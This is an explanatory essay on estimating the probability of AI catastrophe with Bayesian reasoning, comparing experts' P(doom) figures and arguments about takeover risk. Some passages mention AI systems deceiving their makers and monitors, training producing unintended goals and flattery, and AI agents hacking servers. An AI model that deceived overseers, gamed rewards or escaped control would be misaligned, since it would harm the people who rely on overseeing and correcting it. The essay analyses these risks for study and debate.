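# How probable is an AI catastrophe? Bayesian reasoning under deep uncertainty about timelines and implementation

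## What it means to give a probability to an unprecedented catastrophe

For some years, AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, and their estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Most of them have in mind superintelligent AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, and nobody knows when one will arrive or how its makers will build and train it. There are also no past events similar enough to its arrival for us to calculate how often they end in catastrophe. The disagreement over the estimates is therefore partly about AI and partly about what a probability means when there are no past cases to count.

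### Credence, and two rules for handling it

Probability can mean frequency, as when a fair die lands on six in about a sixth of throws. In that sense "the probability that AI destroys humanity" has no value, because history happens only once. Probability can also mean credence, or degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. People can make that comparison even for an event no one has seen before. Jurors make a rough version of it when they judge a crime that happened once, and engineers do the same when they assess a bridge of a new design.

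Textbooks often explain credences through bets instead. If your credence in a claim is 0.1, then 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. This explanation works badly for human extinction because no one would be left to collect the dollar, a problem the urn comparison avoids.

Credences are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. The credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 100%. A broad claim must get at least as much credence as a narrower claim that implies it, so anyone who gives 5% to AI killing everyone in a single year must give at least 5% to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity in that year. Consistency requires little more than this, so two consistent people can hold credences of 0.1% and 90% in the same catastrophe. Only evidence could bring their credences closer together.

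Bayes's theorem is the rule for taking evidence into account. It is simplest in odds, where a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4. The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman wonders whether it rained overnight. Based on the forecast, her prior is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees that the pavement is wet. On her street, the pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of a street-cleaning lorry, after 15% of dry ones (all these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4 and her credence in rain rises to 0.6. If the lorry wet the street as reliably as rain does, the ratio would be 1 and the wet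 pavement would not change her credence. A prior of exactly 0 would stay at 0 whatever she saw, which is a good reason to reserve 0 for contradictions.

The second rule, the law of total probability, builds one overall credence out of several scenarios. For a catastrophe C and a scenario S, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

In a CNN interview of September 2026, quoted in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained that a flat 10% risk "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He preferred to split the future into right paths, on which the risk is very low, and wrong paths, on which it could be higher than 10%. The flat figure and the split can express the same belief. If, to use invented numbers, the right path has a probability of 0.6 and a risk of 2%, and the wrong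 path a probability of 0.4 and a risk of 22%, the total risk is 0.012 + 0.088 = 0.10. The split is more useful to people who can influence which path the world takes, but it doesn't replace the total, which still depends on how likely the right path is. Amodei didn't estimate that likelihood in the answer that The Tribune quotes.

Each P(C | S) is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given some assumption. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the risk at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Suppose another person agrees with him but thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that happening this century. If AI short of superintelligence posed no risk, that person could report a 5% risk for the century. The two estimates would seem to conflict if Irving's were quoted without its condition.

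### Deep uncertainty, and the trouble with keeping score

A roulette player faces ordinary risk, because the wheel has a known number of pockets and the casino can calculate its expected profit. A life insurer is almost as well placed, because it has tables of how many people die at each age. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

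AI catastrophe fits that description. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, gave the reason in a BBC interview reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*: "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us." An incomplete list of outcomes is perhaps the easiest part of that description to overlook. In a Financial Times column of September 2026, the economist and columnist Tim Harford retells a story about the strategic planners of a large mainframe computer maker. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still not have helped the company.

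A person can still have a credence, but its basis is different. A casino's 10% comes from the construction of the wheel, whereas a 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios explained in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) object in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that listeners miss this difference. People are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so they give a guess stated as a percentage more authority than the same guess in words.

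People usually judge whether someone's guesses deserve trust by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Checking this requires many forecasts, because a single day, wet or dry, is compatible with a 30% chance of rain.

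Extinction makes this much worse. Suppose one person gives a 10% probability to AI killing everyone by 2036 and another gives 0.1% (invented figures). If humanity is still here in 2036, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. An onlooker who began evenly split between them should then give the lower figure about 53%. If humanity is gone, nobody is left to compare the forecasts, so the only result anyone could ever record favours the lower figure, and only slightly.

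The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Forecasters can still build a record on smaller AI harms, such as losses of money or of a thousand lives, and he thinks we might learn something from these about the larger ones. How much we can learn depends on whether the large disaster would be a bigger version of the small ones or a different kind of event, and we can't tell which from a good record on small disasters.

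### Which catastrophe, and by when

People who talk about AI catastrophe mean at least three different things. The first is human extinction. The second is lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently and severely lose their power over the future. "Existential catastrophe" covers both. The third, which most forecasting studies call a "catastrophe", is the death of at least 10% of humanity within a few years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. A pandemic that someone designed with AI could meet this third definition without being existential if it killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge of their own affairs. An AI takeover could, at least in principle, disempower humanity without killing anyone.

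The probability of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on which outcome counts as one. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study that drew on 89 superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments) and other experts. Its estimates for the end of the century were 2.1% for AI killing at least a tenth of the population and less than a fifth of that, 0.38%, for AI causing extinction. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave about 20% to an AI takeover and about 50% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and either figure could be reported as his probability of catastrophe.

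Amodei's 25% is the best-known example of a probability that reached readers without a clearly defined outcome. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his P(doom), the popular name for a person's probability of existential catastrophe from AI. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He didn't specify what would count as going badly, or by when. The same article defined P(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his answer more broadly, as covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks, while Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

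His words fit the broad reading better. The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling future. If he meant them literally, "really, really badly" must cover every outcome short of a splendid one, and extinction can only be part of that. He may have been speaking loosely on a stage. Either way, we can't get an extinction estimate from the remark.

### How P(doom) reached the newspapers

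The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and the risks of AI. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most eminent scientists, began to warn the public. Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

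The general press began covering the subject in earnest in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios says his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the probability at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Insiders had said comparable things for years, and Harford admits it is unclear why this post drew such a strong reaction. He suspects the reason was its timing, soon after AI agents had hacked the servers of the company Hugging Face.

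Hubinger's figure referred to a stated outcome within ten years, or by 2036, but within days some news coverage had misreported the date. Coxon had written that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) keeps the two statements apart, but the summary above it gives a risk of more than 10% "this decade", and The Irish Times gives more than 10% before the next football World Cup, in 2030. The error matters because, if we assume for simplicity that Hubinger's risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030. He has also called the risk from existing models low, so he presumably expects more of the danger to fall in the later years.

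Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight the day after the resignation. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* identifies the programme as the source of his remarks that a risk as low as 1% would be a "very foolish" assumption and that 10% seemed not unreasonable, "but nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is unclear what rules out 1%. Hinton would have to answer that ignorance itself counts against a very low number. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, drew the opposite lesson. He said of the 10%, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," in a podcast interview reported by Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

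Here are some of the figures in circulation, with whatever outcome and date came attached.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | none given | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | about 20% | "doom" | none given | Scribner |
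| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | all humans killed | within a decade | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | all humans killed | within a decade | NDTV |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom" | none given | Scribner |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | virtually none | extinction | by 2030 | Geo News |

Three of the seven figures specify both an outcome and a date. For the other four, the reader has to guess the outcome, the date or both. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. A person's figure can also depend on whether he takes other people's opinions into account. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10–20% after allowing for the views of others.

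Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told readers of her book *Prophecy* that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", a passage that The Irish Times quotes. Some of the scatter has a duller cause, which is that people are answering different questions. But no choice of definitions will reconcile Yampolskiy with LeCun. The disagreement that remains, over what someone with so little to go on should believe, has produced four positions:

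- People who know this little about when superintelligent AI will arrive and how its makers will build it cannot justify a credence in catastrophe close to zero.
- Catastrophe is the likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, because most of the ways in which such a project could go end badly for humans.
- A low estimate is justified, because catastrophe would require a series of doubtful steps and people would have many chances to interrupt it.
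- No single number is warranted, because neither the evidence nor any tested method picks one out.

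## The case that uncertainty rules out a very low estimate

Anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand is 99.9% sure that there won't be one. Many people who worry about AI think nobody knows enough about superintelligent systems to be that sure. Others argue that because nobody can predict what AI will do, no particular disaster deserves much worry. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, called this argument a fallacy and accused the economist Tyler Cowen of making it. Alexander put existential risk from AI at 33%, so he thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to think AI is safe.

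Uncertainty about AI isn't a reason to expect either catastrophe or safety. It takes some arithmetic to get from "nobody knows" to "the risk can't be close to zero".

### A sum over dates and systems

The law of total probability supplies the missing step. List the ways in which superintelligent AI might arrive, by date and by how its makers build it, and add a case for its not arriving at all. Each case adds its credence times its conditional risk to the total. None of these products can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one of them. For a catastrophe C and any single case S:

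P(C) ≥ P(C | S) × P(S)

One case with a modest weight and a modest risk therefore sets a minimum for the whole estimate, however safe the other cases are. In the following example, C is an existential catastrophe caused by AI this century, and all the credences and risks are invented. How to choose such weights is a separate problem.

| Superintelligent AI arrives | Credence | Conditional risk | Product |
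|---|---|---|---|
| by 2035 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2036 to 2060 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2061 to 2100 | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| not this century | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.1% |

The woman who holds these credences is fairly optimistic. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem won't come up this century, and even if superintelligent AI arrives within a decade, she gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Her total probability of catastrophe is still about one in 24. If she became convinced that arrival after 2035 carried no risk, the 2% from the first row would remain.

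She can split each row further by implementation. She might give half of the first row's weight to a hurried project with a risk of 18% and half to a slow, careful one with a risk of 2%, which keeps the average at 10%. The hurried project contributes 1.8 percentage points to her total and the careful one only 0.2, so evidence that the careful project is safer would hardly change the total.

The cases can also be whole views of AI. In the draft essay *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines Harriet, who can't choose between three of them. She gives 5% to a view on which superintelligent AI is almost certain to kill everyone, 70% to a more hopeful view with a risk of 1%, and 25% to the view that AI is in another hype cycle and the risk is about one in a trillion. Her total is 5.7%, and 5 points of that come from a view she thinks is 95% likely to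 be wrong. If she moved 4 points of credence from that view to the hopeful one, her total would drop to 1.7%. Almost any change in her opinion of the optimistic views would therefore leave the floor in place, but the floor is quite sensitive to how much credence she gives the gloomiest one.

### Running the sum backwards

Suppose someone accepts the 70% chance that superintelligent AI arrives this century, but puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe from it below 0.1%. The average risk if it arrives then has to be below 0.001 / 0.7, or about 0.14%. If 700 civilisations in our position built superintelligent AI, this person would expect no more than one of them to suffer such a catastrophe.

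In some fields, people can justify that much confidence by counting past accidents. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, assuming 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so there is no record to count from. Confident figures without such a record can be badly wrong. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers for their own estimate, and they put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

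A good theory can sometimes replace a count of past cases. Physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays constantly produce similar collisions, many of them far more energetic, and these have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. We can observe no comparable natural test of superintelligent AI.

Someone could also get an estimate below 0.14% by combining several safeguards and assuming that they fail independently. Under that assumption, three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But an AI that could deceive its makers during testing might also deceive the people who monitor it afterwards, and then the monitoring would add little to the testing.

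The remaining grounds for confidence are historical. People have feared many technologies that didn't destroy them, and such base rates are a large part of the case for a low estimate. They are reasonable grounds for confidence, but weak support for an estimate as low as 0.14% if AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that affects the risk.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that someone does produce an argument for a tiny risk, and that it looks sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why we still can't adopt its figure as our credence. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

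P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument supplies only the first factor, P(X | A). To get a credence in X, we also need the probability that the argument contains a serious flaw and the probability of X if it does.

An argument might yield a risk of one in a million but have a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5% (these numbers are also invented). The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.05%. That is about 500 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the argument until it yielded one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.05%. Only a check that made a flaw less likely, or an independent reason to think the danger small, could lower it.

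A 1% chance of a flaw isn't a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if all biomedical journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers at Los Alamos were excellent physicists who knew that lives depended on their prediction. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, because their model neglected a reaction of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb.

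The main test case in the paper is the Large Hadron Collider, which the physics laboratory CERN was then about to switch on near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or clumps of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of the same. For an earlier collider at Brookhaven, near New York, physicists had put the chance of a strange-matter disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. Their calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did point out a flaw in 2005, when the Brookhaven machine had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since observers can only find themselves on a planet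 that has survived.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was better because it combined several arguments. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that argument failed too, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars showed that such a black hole would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues approved of this design but still asked how low the risk had to be for the experiment to be worthwhile. If we would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, which they considered generous, the risk given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and concluded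 that the safety report shouldn't be the final word, though not that the collider was dangerous.

After Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw, they corrected the calculation and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the bound it replaced. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) is the risk we would believe in if we had never heard the argument. I invented the 5% used for it in the example above. A sceptic who put it at 0.005% would get a total of about 1.5 in a million, barely above the argument's own figure. The formula shows that a very low estimate needs more support than one clever argument, but how much more depends on what we thought beforehand.

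### Chappell's short argument and Häggström's 10%

Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gets by with less arithmetic. Chappell is a philosopher, and he wrote the post, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for colleagues who don't think AI safety is worth discussing. His premises are roughly these:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance to its happening within five years.
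2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people may gradually lose their power over the future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. The 1% is a credence in arrival, and he gives no number for the catastrophe. If "can't be confident" meant, for example, a 20% chance of not surviving, the floor for the next five years would be only 0.2%. That is enough to support his conclusion, which is about what deserves attention.

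A commenter under the post rejected the first premise, arguing that any particular decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligent AI and that today's language models lack abilities it would require. Chappell replied that ours is not a randomly chosen decade. Superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive in a period when progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. The commenter answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do in 1843, a century before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. But Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle and still have left 1% for the alternative. Chappell seems to be right about this, because we should expect to find many failures among hopes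 that have a 1% chance of coming true.

An undated essay, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, assumes even less. It argues that AI is likely to change life on Earth faster than anything before it, and that rapid change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things, so the result could be very bad for humans. The essay deliberately claims only that this could happen and gives no probability. This makes the argument hard to refute, but someone who accepts all of it can still think the risk is one in a billion.

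In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that killing everyone is wrong. Häggström replied that their argument requires three contested claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that whoever knows them is compelled to act on them. He doubted that all three hold but gave the combination some credence, and accepted that this lowers the risk.

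The possibility that an AI would discover objective morality and act on it can't lower the risk very far unless we are very confident in it. If the risk were 10% without this possibility and zero with it, a person would have to be 99% sure of it to arrive at 0.1%. The risk might not be zero even then, since Häggström notes that objective morality might require replacing humans with something that feels more pleasure.

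Häggström worried in a footnote that readers would take "nonzero" to mean "very small", so he gave his own credence in an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years, which was around the 10% that Toby Ord had suggested in 2020. The floor argument alone would not have led him to a figure that high, and he referred readers to a book for his reasons.

### Aliens, simulators and muggers

If ignorance were enough to justify a sizeable probability, it would justify one for any frightening story. For example, nobody knows for certain that a hostile alien fleet isn't on its way. If we assign a 5% chance to its arrival this century, and a 50% chance that we wouldn't survive it, the risk is 2.5%. That estimate is unfounded because we had no reason to choose 5%. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, we should ask for the evidence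 behind a probability.

The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection hardest. *The nontrivial probability gambit* (Thorstad 2025) mainly attacks claims about the very long-term future, but its complaint applies here too. Thorstad argues that some writers, instead of defending a bold claim with evidence, say that it must deserve at least 1% and then appeal to the enormous stakes. The same could be said for any claim, however absurd. His example is a future in which captors bind all of humanity and play Christmas carols at them for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10^-100. Low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the future, because most such claims exclude one another and at most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can have 1% each. So a very low credence can be the default and needn't be a sign of overconfidence.

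Chappell replied in the comments that the carols are far less credible than the claims he takes seriously, and that his 1% was an illustration for people with priors similar to his. This concedes a good deal to Thorstad, who wanted the disagreement to be about which stories are credible.

There is much more reason to expect superintelligent AI to arrive than to expect the alien fleet. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, prominent scientists in the field think they might succeed, and no known law of physics stands in the way. The evidence is thinner for the conditional risk, meaning the probability of existential catastrophe if superintelligent AI does arrive. Such a catastrophe could at least come about in many ways, whereas the carols require one absurd detail after another. But the reasons for thinking that superintelligent AI might escape human control are mostly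 arguments, and a person who finds them weak can still say that the default applies.

The same weighted sum can also set a ceiling. In a discussion of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a commenter supposed that the probability of about 99 in 100 speculative risks would fall to 1% on closer study, while one in 100 might rise to certainty. Before that study, the credence in any one of them should then be at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. Another commenter thought this was ungenerous, since a person might have considered only ten such risks and found AI to be the one that grew. That would raise the ceiling to about 11%. Both calculations are valid and differ only in their weights.

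In titotal's puzzle, a careful person gets the weights wrong. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose makers will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When pressed for numbers, he tries to express total ignorance by giving 1% credence to the risk being between 10^-100 and 10^-99, another 1% to its being between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on, up to a last 1% for a risk between 0.1 and 1. His median is 10^-50. The journalist calculates the average and reports in a headline that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of simulation shutdown.

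The journalist's arithmetic is correct. About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the last slice, where the cosmologist gave a 1% credence to living in a world of extreme danger. Several commenters on titotal's essay concluded that the cosmologist didn't believe his own numbers. One pointed out that his lower limit of 10^-100 was arbitrary. If he had continued down to 10^-1000, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300, and with no lower limit it would have shrunk to zero. Another commenter applied the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical rule for representing ignorance, and got 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so anyone who wants to set a minimum has to base it on actual beliefs.

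One way to test whether people believe the weights they assign is to ask how they would act on them. titotal imagines a device that would permanently protect us from a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The cosmologist, who puts the risk of a shutdown at 1 in 230, should switch it on. titotal thinks that would be mad, and most people would probably agree, which suggests that none of us believes the risk is anywhere near 1 in 230. Harriet should ask herself a similar question about her 5% weight. If she chose it because giving a view less than 5% seemed rude, her 5.7% estimate deserves no more trust than the cosmologist's headline figure.

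titotal also complains that this way of reasoning favours risks that are hard to disprove. Astronomers can put the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid this century at around one in a million because they have evidence, whereas nobody can do the same for simulators. That is true, and for a risk with some positive reason behind it, it is how things should be, because evidence is what entitles people to very low numbers. One commenter suggested a better headline: an expert gives 1% to our living in a high-risk world. The natural response to that is to find out whether we do.

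Pascal's mugging is a different worry, about decisions. An unarmed stranger threatens to torture a trillion trillion people in another universe unless you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is absurdly small. But if you decide by multiplying that chance by the number of victims, he can always name a number large enough to get the wallet. Anyone who says that the stakes of AI justify precautions, however small the probability of catastrophe, is open to the same trick.

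Price discusses the mugging because his own principle might seem to invite it. The principle, which he calls "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. He also thinks the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the danger, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial because we dread convicting the innocent. One objection is that if tiny probabilities matter this much, the principle would forbid almost everything. Price admits that this is a reasonable concern, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from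 tiny".

This is a good reply to someone who accepts a figure like 4.1%, because a risk that large is an ordinary one rather than a mugging. It doesn't help against someone who thinks the experts' figures are baseless and the true risk is one in a billion. Appealing to the burden of proof doesn't help either, since a jury can acquit for lack of proof without thinking the defendant innocent. We can use Price's principle to decide how low our credence must be before we may ignore the danger, but not to decide what our credence should be.

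Other replies answer the mugger's argument directly. Chappell is inclined to treat astronomical stakes as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Ord and colleagues considered a milder version of the problem, asking whether we may still drop a pencil if no argument for safety is ever certain. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Superintelligent AI is different because people can describe mechanisms by which it might do harm. They can also describe disasters it might prevent, which matters for deciding whether to build it but not for the probability that it causes a catastrophe.

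### Where the confidence has to go

The sum limits which beliefs are consistent with one another, even though it can't produce an estimate from ignorance. The table gives the highest average conditional risk a person can accept while keeping the total for the century at 0.1% or 1%, assuming that AI short of superintelligence poses no existential risk.

| Credence that superintelligent AI arrives this century | Highest conditional risk for a total of 0.1% | Highest conditional risk for a total of 1% |
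|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |

Someone who is very uncertain about both whether superintelligent AI will arrive this century and whether people could control it can't consistently put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%. If they think there is a 10% chance that people would fail to control it, they must be 99% sure that it won't arrive this century to reach an estimate that low. If they expect it to arrive, they must be almost certain that it would go well. Either kind of confidence might be justified, but the first requires evidence of obstacles to building such a system, and the second requires reasons to trust it.

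The limit is looser for shorter periods. Jensen Huang's "virtually none" was about extinction by 2030. Someone who gives superintelligent AI a 1% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% risk if it does, gets 0.1% for that period and could still accept 4.1% for the century. The limit also gives much less reason to reject an estimate of 1% than one of 0.1%. Someone who gives arrival a 20% chance can reach a total of 1% with a conditional risk of 5%, which is not a complacent estimate.

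Ord and colleagues point out that uncertainty about an argument lowers an extremely high probability, just as it raises an extremely low one. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. If that estimate rests on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% if the argument were flawed, the total probability is 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 92%. Doom is still likely, but the chance of survival has risen from one in 10,000 to about one in 12.

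## The case that catastrophe is the likely outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, think our ignorance of how a superintelligent AI would work supports a risk estimate much higher than the minimum of a few per cent. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill every human on Earth. This claim is conditional on someone building such a system, so a reader can accept it and still hope that nobody does.

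### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their confidence with a chess analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement. A novice playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, since he would have to be at least as good as Stockfish, but he can easily predict that he will lose. They think the same holds for AI in the real world, and that as a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will get what it is after.

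The novice also knows that programmers built Stockfish to win. If he didn't know whether its goal was to win, to lose or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, he couldn't predict how the game would end. To predict that humans lose, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further claim, that almost any goal a superintelligent AI might have would be bad for us.

In an early essay, *Disjunctions, antipredictions, etc*, Yudkowsky described how he thinks about a future he can't foresee. He tries to ask which possibilities are open and which are ruled out, and he expects only a few claims to seem unavoidable. One of them is apparently that humans will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

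Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book neither lays out its premises cleanly nor offers a theory that data could refute. The argument seems to need at least these three:

1. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.
2. Few of the goals it might end up with leave room for humans.
3. A system far more capable than humans gets its way.

### What training leaves open

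Yudkowsky and Soares, in another part of the online supplement, imagine a company training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might equally come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Each of these motives would get the barn painted, so training would reward them all. They would lead to different behaviour only once the AI became smarter or its circumstances changed.

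Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so evolution gave them a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nutritious food at the time. Now that we can make whatever we like, the tastiest food is unhealthy. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect something similar from gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score. Gradient descent tends to find whatever mechanism most easily raises that score. They think this is partly why chatbots flatter people. The developers wanted helpful systems, but training rewarded whatever made users press the thumbs-up button.

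Yudkowsky and Soares also asked people in an online poll whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. Since humans have 46 chromosomes, this would spread a person's genes as much as having about 21,739 children. Around 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously. Because 51% said yes, it also supports a milder conclusion than theirs, that evolution's training may have failed only in part.

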